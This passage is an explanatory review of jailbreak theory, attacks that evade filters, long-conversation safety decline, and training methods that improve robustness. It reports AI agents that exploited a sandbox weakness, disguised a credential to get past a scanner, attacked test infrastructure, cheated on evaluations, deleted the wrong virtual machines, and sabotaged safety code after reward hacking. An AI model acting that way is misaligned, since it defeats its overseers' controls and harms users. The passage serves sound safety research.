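Even so, more than a third of HarmBench attempts succeeded. Ordinary preference training had barely improved on the starting model on that benchmark, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much the penalty matters in a model with extensive safety training. The theorem still applies after the change, because the frozen model gives harmful answers some probability even with the safety instruction.

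### Changing the decision without changing the meaning

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for the cause in the network's structure. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the researchers study what happens when those numbers change gradually.

Take a harmful request and a signal inside the model that separates answering from refusing. Let g be the change to the input that would raise this signal fastest. Part of g may work by making the request seem less harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore remove the part of g that lies in U, the set of directions that affect how the model interprets the harmful content. What remains is a refusal-escape direction:

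R = g − proj_U(g)

In an invented example with two dimensions, only the first dimension affects how the model interprets the input, and g is (−3, 2). R, the part of g that doesn't affect the interpretation, is then (0, 2). A small move along R makes an answer more likely but barely changes the harmful meaning. If refusal depended only on that meaning, R would be zero.

They prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from five places in a typical language model:

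- attention, which moves information between tokens
- feed-forward layers, which transform each token's activations
- normalisation steps, which rescale activations
- residual connections, which add a component's input to its output
- the end of the network, where the direction that separates answering from refusing may not match the directions that represent harm.

The contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the final mismatch disappear only if certain equations hold exactly. Otherwise they appear at nearly every input in the region under study. The attention and feed-forward layers have to cancel them, and the model also needs those layers to answer harmless requests.

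The proof that these requirements conflict relies on a property of real-analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes polynomials. If two polynomials match along a short interval, they match everywhere, and the same holds for real-analytic functions on a connected region. So if the layers cancel R exactly on a region of harmful inputs, that also determines what they do on harmless inputs in the surrounding connected region. Unless that happens to be exactly the behavior required on harmless inputs, no choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

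The conflict is much less certain if the cancellation only has to be approximate. One polynomial can stay very close to another on a short interval and differ greatly elsewhere. A model might likewise reduce R to almost nothing on harmful requests and remain useful on others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice and that they have not proved every real model faces the conflict. Their proof also applies only where the model's computation follows a single smooth formula, so it might not cover a model that sends harmful and harmless requests through different sub-networks.

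They also examined successful jailbreaks of five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights, using 100 examples for each combination of model and attack method. They moved gradually from the numbers for the plain request to those for the jailbreak. In many cases, the model first gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of that path, and nearly all of the local shift towards answering lay along R. The final mismatch contributed most consistently.

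This support is weaker than it seems. Chen and colleagues defined the harm-related directions as those that affected refusal of the plain request, so R was zero for that request by definition. The tokens that a jailbreak adds lie outside those directions, so their influence counts towards R almost automatically. They have not yet compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, or tested whether suppressing R prevents jailbreaks.

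### Existence and the cost of discovery

A proof that at least one 28-sentence prompt jailbreaks a model does not show which one. At 20 tokens per sentence, such a prompt has 560 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁸⁰⁰ prompts of that length. Similarly, every password-protected account has an input that opens it, but the account is still secure if nobody can find that input in a reasonable time.

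Wolf and colleagues partly close this gap by showing that most sufficiently long texts generated by the bad part will work as prompts, if the evidence per sentence does not vary too much. They acknowledge that an attacker has no access to the bad part, but their stand-in for it was good enough for the behaviours they tested. To use Chen and colleagues' directions, an attacker would need to compute gradients, which normally requires the model's weights. Moving along R may also produce numbers that match no actual token.

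How much a smaller α helps depends on what the attacker can do. If training cuts α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², someone who keeps sending a neutral prompt needs about a trillion attempts, instead of a million, before the bad part appears. Someone who can write text that strongly favours the bad part needs about 55 sentences instead of 28. The reduction therefore protects very well against accidents but may do little to stop a skilled attacker.

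Limiting the length of prompts would not make the theorem guarantee safety, because the formula gives a length at which some prompt works, and shorter ones may work too. The proofs also don't establish a minimum computing time or number of attempts for an attack. Wei and colleagues needed only a few dozen methods to defeat the leading models of 2023, so attacks were easy to find then. Experiments are needed to tell whether this is still true of newer models.

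### Models without the dangerous knowledge

A model that never learned how to make a particular weapon, or has fully lost that knowledge, could still be persuaded to try to answer. The proofs would then predict that the model fails to refuse, but not that its answer is dangerous.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem may still apply to a model without dangerous knowledge if the score measures willingness to help. It doesn't apply if the score measures accurate dangerous help, because no part of the model reliably provides that. Su and colleagues explicitly assume that harmful answers learned in pretraining survive later training, so their result doesn't cover a model without those answers. Refusal-escape directions concern only the choice between refusing and answering, and could exist in a model whose answers were useless.

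Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model only partly avoids this problem. A user might supply the missing facts in the prompt, or the model might work them out from general science. Some kinds of harm, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, rely almost entirely on knowledge that a useful model needs.

### Whether filters and classifiers escape

Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control a model while it is in use, such as changing its activations. Their theorem concerns the text a language model generates, so it does not directly cover a separate classifier that labels text as safe or harmful. Their result on choosing the best of n answers does not rule one out either, because the procedure it covers must return one of the answers, while a classifier used as a filter could reject all of them.

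Classifiers face related problems, however. Su and colleagues took their geometric approach from research on classifiers. A classifier built like a language model could probably also have input directions that change its verdict without changing the text's meaning, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a limit on filters that check prompts. An attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks harmless. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

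The theorem shows that some possible models have no fast and reliable prompt filter, but not that any existing model is among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived. The proof does make precise Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards need to be as capable as the model. The theorem would not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, but developers would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

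An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful answers can still be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. Their proof concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plainly written instructions for making a known weapon are much closer to that case, so an attacker trying to get them past a competent output filter would usually have to disguise the answer as well as the request.

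## How ordinary use reaches the gaps

The attackers in the proofs and in most of the experiments so far search for inputs that make a model fail, but ordinary users can reach such inputs without trying. Some talk to a chatbot every night for months, some write in a less common language, and some leave a model to work on their computer for hours. If a developer's safety examples are mostly short exchanges in a few widely spoken languages, all of these uses produce out-of-distribution inputs.

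An unsafe output under these conditions can have causes other than safety training failing to carry over. Suppose a model lists tools for cutting down a stop sign at the end of a long conversation. Its refusals may not extend to conversations of that length. It may have mistaken the user for a member of a road crew. Or training may have rewarded it for pleasing the user or finishing any task it was given. Training on more examples of refusals in long conversations would help in the first case. It would do little about a misunderstanding, and continued rewards for pleasing users or finishing tasks could undo its effect.

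### Safety in long conversations

OpenAI, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published this after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. Lawsuits over such cases contain detailed allegations about what ChatGPT wrote, but even a proven case would not show how often the safeguards fail.

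A longer conversation is more likely to contain an unsafe reply, even if the model's safety doesn't degrade, because it contains more replies. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI's statement implies that the chance for each reply also rises as the conversation continues. Testing this requires comparing replies from different points in a conversation. Ideally, the user's messages would be equally difficult throughout, because a distressed person's later messages may be harder to answer well than the earlier ones.

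Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI based these test conversations on real situations and chose ones likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that after the same update, the share of acceptable replies on other difficult tests rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older version was likely to score poorly. Even so, such a large change between versions seven weeks apart suggests that targeted training can correct much of this behaviour.

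OpenAI introduced a harder kind of test before it released GPT-5.3 Instant. A simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can develop in ways that a fixed script would not allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with company policy in these extended conversations:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
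|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5% | 97.6% | 94.7% |

In the self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy about six times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking, although it did slightly better on mental health. Terra, a cheaper and less capable model from the same release, did much better than Sol on self-harm. A developer therefore can't assume a newer or more capable model will keep an earlier model's improvements. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, improved on Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

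These rates come from deliberately difficult conversations and are far higher than in everyday use. When OpenAI had Sol rewrite the final reply in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, about 0.02% of Sol's replies broke the mental-health policy, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found that replies get worse over a conversation in other companies' chatbots too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots three times each, for up to ten turns (a user message and its reply). A model scored each reply from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10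 (clearly harmful).

Across the 810 conversations, scores rose with each turn, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. The simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed. This stopping rule is unlikely to explain the increase, because it removed some of the worst conversations from the later turns, which would tend to lower a simple average there.

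In one group of conversations, however, the scores hardly changed, and in another they rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 as a chatbot, close to the lowest possible score, while the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Because Claude had also played the users and scored the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in those roles, and Claude's average rose only to 1.9. The scores are fairly rough. Their correlation with individual clinicians' ratings was 0.49, though the clinicians agreed even less with one another, at 0.41.

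The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and their messages could become more extreme as the conversation went on, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of content. Content clearly matters, because simulated users without a psychological vulnerability received less concerning replies even with the same six aims. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that safe replies fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of conversation, but it did not show that accumulated context was the only cause.

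*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It selected conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply met its requirements and a later one did not. Because of this selection, the conversations show that the pattern occurs in ordinary use but not how often. Longer conversations don't worsen every kind of behaviour. In tests with factual questions, *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate when they contained misleading material.

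### Why later replies might be less safe

The simplest explanation is that safety training includes too few long conversations, so a model must extend what it learned from short ones. OpenAI's improvements after targeted training fit this explanation but do not establish it, because each new version may differ in other ways. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same safety examples, presented as short exchanges to one copy and late in long conversations to the other.

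Pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, and fine-tuning makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Another explanation, which researchers have tested more directly, is that fine-tuning holds the model to this character only loosely, so a conversation might draw it towards another. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

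Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations. They then computed a direction much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal:

v = mean(activations as the default assistant) − mean(activations in other roles)

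The further a reply's activations lie along v, the more closely the model stays in its assistant character. Coding tasks and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and questions that pressed the models to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it.

The researchers then limited the drift while the models were running, a method they call activation capping. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position in the normal range, the correction to an activation vector h can be written as

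h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) · v

If τ is 5 and the activations have fallen to 2, for instance, capping adds 3 units along v. If they are at 6, capping changes nothing. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful or bizarre replies less common without reducing the models' abilities.

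Since changing the activations changed the replies, drift probably contributes to the problem in these models. However, capping also helped against jailbreaks that give the model a different persona, so it may make replies safer in general instead of only reversing the drift caused by a long conversation. The experiments also don't show how much drift matters in commercial chatbots, whose developers may have trained the assistant character more thoroughly.

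Models may also lose track of what a user has told them. *EUDAIMONIA* cites work by Laban and colleagues in which performance on ordinary tasks fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. A model that forgets part of an instruction could miss the connection between a practical question and a threat the user made an hour earlier. It would then answer the question as if it were harmless, even though it might have refused reliably if it had made the connection.

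OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to make such connections. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced short notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With these notes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes give the model information it would otherwise lack, so this gain doesn't show that its refusals had been weak.

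Preference training on separate replies could also reward behaviour that is harmful only when it accumulates. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that validation and reassurance, which help most users, can reinforce the beliefs or habits that make a vulnerable person ill. A rater who sees one warm reply may reasonably prefer it to a cooler one, without seeing that it is the fiftieth in a row to confirm a delusion. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) similarly describes the danger as dependence that builds up through repeated comfort, with no single obvious violation. The role of preference training is still a hypothesis, because neither study compared models trained with and without rewards for such behaviour.

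### Languages and dialects

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Tamil is usually just using their own language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little available text as in widely used ones, even when the user was not attempting a jailbreak.

By 2025, the gap depended on the model. In Broomfield and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku gave far more harmful answers in Tamil than in English, while the two Gemini models gave no harmful answers in Tamil. Users have no easy way to tell whether their model has this gap.

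Those tests began with requests that were harmful in any language, which most people never make. A more common risk is that a model will miss an indirect sign of distress. *The Slow Drift of Support* notes that language and culture can change both the form of a safety failure and the point at which it appears. For example, a person might express despair through an idiom that literally describes tiredness. A model that took the idiom literally might then treat a question about medication as routine and miss the danger.

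Translating English safety examples, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, would help a model refuse an explicit request in a new language. It would help less with recognising distress, because the translated examples describe situations the way English speakers did. Speakers of a dialect could have the same problem even when the standard form of their language is well represented. To find out, a developer would need test conversations written by people who speak the dialect and raters who understand it.

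### From chat to agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. In chat, the danger usually lies in the user's request, which the model can decline. An agent may be given a harmless request, such as fixing a program, and do something dangerous while carrying it out. There may be no single message that resembles the requests it learned to refuse.

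Anthropic studied this difference in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. The researchers told a pretrained model about such tricks, either through additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the tricks would work.

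The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After they applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

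Three remedies worked. Preventing the model from cheating removed the source of the problem. Using a wider variety of situations in safety training, including ones closer to agent tasks, made the improvement carry over. The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model no longer learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

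In this experiment, a bad incentive produced the misbehaviour, and safety training removed it from chat but not from agent tasks because the safety examples covered a narrow range. The researchers had taught the model about the tricks and selected vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of the rate in products. The experiment does show that the same model can behave well in chat and badly in agent tasks.

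A similar contrast appeared in a commercial model. In simulations based on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In simulated coding tasks inside the company, however, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that one user had authorised it to delete, it wiped three others without asking. OpenAI stresses that such actions remained rare. The two simulations also measured different kinds of behaviour, so they don't directly measure the gap between chat and agent tasks.

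### Incidents in long-running work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees used a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. It also failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not covered.

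In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. A user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and published the result. A misunderstanding might explain why it followed the contest's instructions over the user's, but its search for a way around the sandbox is harder to explain that way.

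In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both gave this purpose, so it had recognised the restriction. Training that rewards solving problems without penalising rule-breaking could produce such behaviour, though OpenAI does not identify the training responsible.

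OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay within its limits for longer, which is direct evidence that forgetting contributed to the problem. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and it can pause the work and alert the user.

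OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays couldn't always recreate the original situation, so the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI had changed both the model and the controls around it, that record doesn't show how much the training alone achieved.

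Models from more than one company behave this way. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested broke the rules of cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs.

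### Separating bad judgement from missing instructions

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding tasks to a mixture of eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. The eagerness looks like a product of incentives. The habit could be too, but it could also come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. AISI found that models, when asked about their rule-breaking, often described it as permitted, and it considered genuine misunderstanding a possible reason.

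Tests of GPT-6 Astra help separate these explanations. In one, the model meets a barrier during an office task, such as a message denying access. The right response is to respect the barrier, so there is little room for misunderstanding. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after training Astra, so Astra's better result is some evidence that its training carried over to new situations. Astra still failed in some runs, mostly where little was at stake.

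OpenAI designed another test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. Models can cheat in this test by breaking into the surrounding test equipment. They aren't told that this is off limits, and many of the assigned problems are nearly impossible. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training Astra on other tasks, but hadn't trained it on this kind of trap. However, the test used only two planted targets, and OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero rate doesn't mean it would respect every limit elsewhere.

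In a third set of tests, the models did office work that involved ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The table shows how often the work ended in an unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
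| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes and about four-fifths of its unauthorised transactions without changing either model's weights. In those cases, Sol could evidently follow the rule once it was given one. Its leaks of private data fell by much less, and Astra's did not fall at all. A model can leak data because it doesn't notice that a file is private or that a recipient shouldn't see it. An instruction to ask before acting does little in those cases, because the model sees no reason to ask.

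## How far better training closes the gap

Training models against the failures described so far made many of them rarer, including Llama3-8B's harmful answers in an artificial script and ChatGPT's failures in difficult mental-health conversations. This evidence suggests that the gaps come from what developers happened to put in the training data, and that better data could close them.

That conclusion holds only if training also helps with kinds of failure its examples don't cover. A model may refuse new requests in a disguise it has seen and still fail when the disguise is new, or when an attacker adapts to the retrained model. Most experiments testing this used small open models, so they are better evidence about training methods than about particular products.

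### Training on failures that testers have found

In adversarial training, red-teamers find disguised requests that work, developers pair each one with a refusal or a safe partial answer, and the next round of training includes the pairs. The ideal objective is to minimise

E_S [ max over τ in T of L(φ, τ(S)) ]

where S is an unsafe request, τ(S) is a disguised version of it, L is the loss and φ stands for the weights. Ordinary training averages over prompts, while this objective counts only the worst disguise of each request. The maximum covers only T, however, the set of disguises that the developer knows or can generate. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted role-play jailbreaks but not other methods.

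WildJailbreak, which earlier experiments used as a test, is also a large training set of this kind. Its 262,000 examples are based on jailbreak tactics from real users' logs and include harmless requests that look dangerous. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the whole set and on a random sample of 2,400 examples, then tested them on jailbreaks from other collections.

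Training on the full set, which has a hundred times as many examples of known tactics as the small set, moderately improved a version of Llama 3.1 without earlier safety training but barely helped Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks fell from 32.1% with the small set to 23.3% with the full set on one collection, S-Eval, and from 33.1% to 14.9% on another, SALAD-Bench. Qwen's rate fell from 27.6% to 24.8% on S-Eval and rose from 10.7% to 12.3% on SALAD-Bench.

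The content of the examples mattered more than their number. After training on TRIDENT-Edge, a set of 19,000 examples that language models wrote in the voices of many personas, Llama had unsafe-reply rates of only 7.3% and 1.2% on the same two collections. The training also made it refuse far more harmless requests.

### Reasoning from written rules

An example of a refusal shows the model what to do in one case, and the model has to infer the rule. OpenAI researchers introduced Deliberative Alignment in 2024 to teach models the rules directly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes how developers build the training examples for this method.

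Developers start with prompts labelled by kind of harm. A strong reasoning model is given each prompt with the written policy for that kind of harm, works out how the policy applies, and responds. The developers use a reward model to filter out poor results. They then remove the policy and train a student model to produce the same reasoning and response from the prompt alone, so the student must learn to recall the relevant rule. They often follow this with reinforcement learning.

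For the stop-sign question, the reasoning might include the company's policy against helping with vandalism, the risk that a missing sign causes a collision, and the possibility that the user only wants a damaged sign replaced. This could carry over to a disguised version of the question because the model would first work out what the user is asking. Restating requests in plain text helped Llama3-8B in a similar way.

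*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that when researchers sampled several answers from refusal-trained models to each unfamiliar jailbreak and kept the best, safety improved significantly as the number of samples grew. The researchers conclude that the models already knew enough to respond safely, but that refusal training had taught them superficial shortcuts that failed to bring out this knowledge on unfamiliar attacks. They instead trained the model to reason about every query from guidelines that cover safety from several perspectives, and they report much better results on attacks outside the training distribution.

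Sampling is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. A model that refused at random half the time would have a 99.6% chance of refusing at least once in eight attempts. The success of the reasoning training is better evidence, because the trained model has to choose the safe response itself.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that some of the uncertainty remains after such training. They trained six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on reasoning from larger and smaller teacher models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that a student failed, more than half of its responses were safe. The student had evidently learned to reason about safety but not to reach the same decision every time.

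The unsafe responses also stayed closer to the student's original behaviour. The researchers compared the student with the model it had been before this training, averaging the divergence over the L tokens of the prompt and response:

(1/L) Σₜ KL(π_student(· | y_<ₜ) ‖ π_original(· | y_<ₜ))

On average, the two models' activations were more alike for unsafe responses than for safe ones. Some difference is to be expected, since the training added safety reasoning and a response that uses it will differ more from the original model. But the difference was large enough to be useful. When the response whose activations least resembled the original model's was chosen from a set of eight, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. This selection method also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on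 general knowledge.

Larger teacher models gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers did more damage to the students' other abilities. One student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its general performance after learning from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's original method can avoid this mismatch by training a reasoning model on its own reasoning, so these experiments may understate what the method achieves in a leading model. They may also overstate the students' safety, because the same safety classifier filtered the training examples, supplied the reward and judged the results.

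### The same decision on plain and disguised requests

Jailbreaks exploit the fact that disguising a request can change how a model responds to it. Consistency training addresses this by pairing a plain request with a disguised version and teaching the model to treat both the same way. In the older form of the method, the model answers the plain request once, then learns to give the same answer to the disguised one.

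Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own response to the disguised request x′. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request x then scores every token of that response. The quantity that training reduces is, for token t,

δₜ = log π(yₜ | y_<ₜ, x′) − log π_ref(yₜ | y_<ₜ, x)

Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to starting its response to a disguised stop-sign question with a particular word of agreement, and the frozen copy, which is given the plain question, assigns that word 0.1%. Then δ is log 500, or about 6.2, and training makes the word much less likely. If the model assigns the first word of a refusal a probability of 20% and the frozen copy assigns it 90%, δ is about −1.5 and training makes that word more likely. Su and colleagues made a similar comparison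 when they gave the frozen model in the KL penalty a safer version of the prompt, but here the comparison is the whole training signal.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each with a jailbroken version, and tested them on 100 different requests. All the jailbreaks placed the request in a role play or an invented scenario. Before training, 32% to 38% of the test jailbreaks worked. Afterwards, at most about 1% worked. The older method did nearly as well.

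The two methods differed more against an attacker that adapted. For each trained model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write jailbreaks against it. Each attacker then had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each of 83 requests it had not practised on. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No consistency training | Imitating a fixed answer | Scoring the model's own responses |
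|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract and main text give different averages for the older method, so those figures are uncertain. The low rates for the new method are consistent throughout the paper, but with 83 requests, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

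These results are strong for such a small training set, but they cover only new requests in a familiar style. The attacker started with examples of the same role-play jailbreaks used to train the defence, and the tests included no ciphers, foreign languages or optimised suffixes. The method also needs a frozen copy of the model that already refuses the plain request, so it can only extend existing refusals to new forms of a request.

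Jailbreak training with the new method sometimes greatly reduced a model's other abilities. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on mathematics, while gpt-oss-20b lost only 5.0 and 2.2 points. The older method blocked every attack on gpt-oss-20b but cut its scores to 3.5% and 6.8%, which left the model almost useless on both tests.

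Han and colleagues also tested a larger difference between training and use. They gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, for example that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for toddlers, and trained the model to mention such facts without being told them. The training questions concerned medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test questions concerned animals, children and outdoor activities. The new method beat imitation in two of three models and matched it in the third, so some of what the models learned carried over to new subjects.

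### Practice at spotting misleading questions

Training on questions that have nothing to do with safety could also teach a model to look past a disguise. Wang and colleagues collected 72,000 trick questions from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese internet forum. In a typical one, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. During training, a frozen copy of the model scored the model's responses. Only the copy was given a note explaining each trick.

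Some of the models then went through the safety training described at the start, which used 5,000 plain requests. Practising on the trick questions before this training lowered the failure rate on WildJailbreak more than the training alone did, from 83% to 73% for DeepSeek-R1, from 74% to 53% for Qwen3-4B and from 65% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. The rate was lower in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three benchmarks, by an average of 12 percentage points. Neither stage was designed to teach jailbreaks, so these results are better evidence that the training carries over to new disguises than a test on familiar ones would be.

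Nearly half or more of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, and the refusal rate on harmless questions rose by 0.8 to 2 points compared with safety training alone. The researchers ran each setting only once. They found 681 safety-related questions among the 72,000 but did not repeat the experiment without them.

The models' written reasoning suggests that, after safety training, those trained with and without the trick questions were about equally good at working out what a disguised request asked for. But the models that had practised on the questions were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule to their response before any harmful planning began. This fits the earlier finding that some reasoning models detect danger and then answer anyway.

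Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on what such training can guarantee. In their simplified linear model, a disguise shifts the network's internal representation of a request by at most

ρ · [ cos α · √(E/μ) / κ + L · sin α ]

Here ρ is the size of the change in surface features, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation covered in training. E is the remaining training error, μ and κ measure how varied the training questions were, and L is the model's sensitivity to changes that training did not cover. If α is zero, better training can shrink the whole expression. If α is 60 degrees, even perfect training (E = 0) leaves a possible shift of 0.87ρL. The researchers did not measure these quantities in their models, so the formula shows why coverage might matter but does not predict a failure rate.

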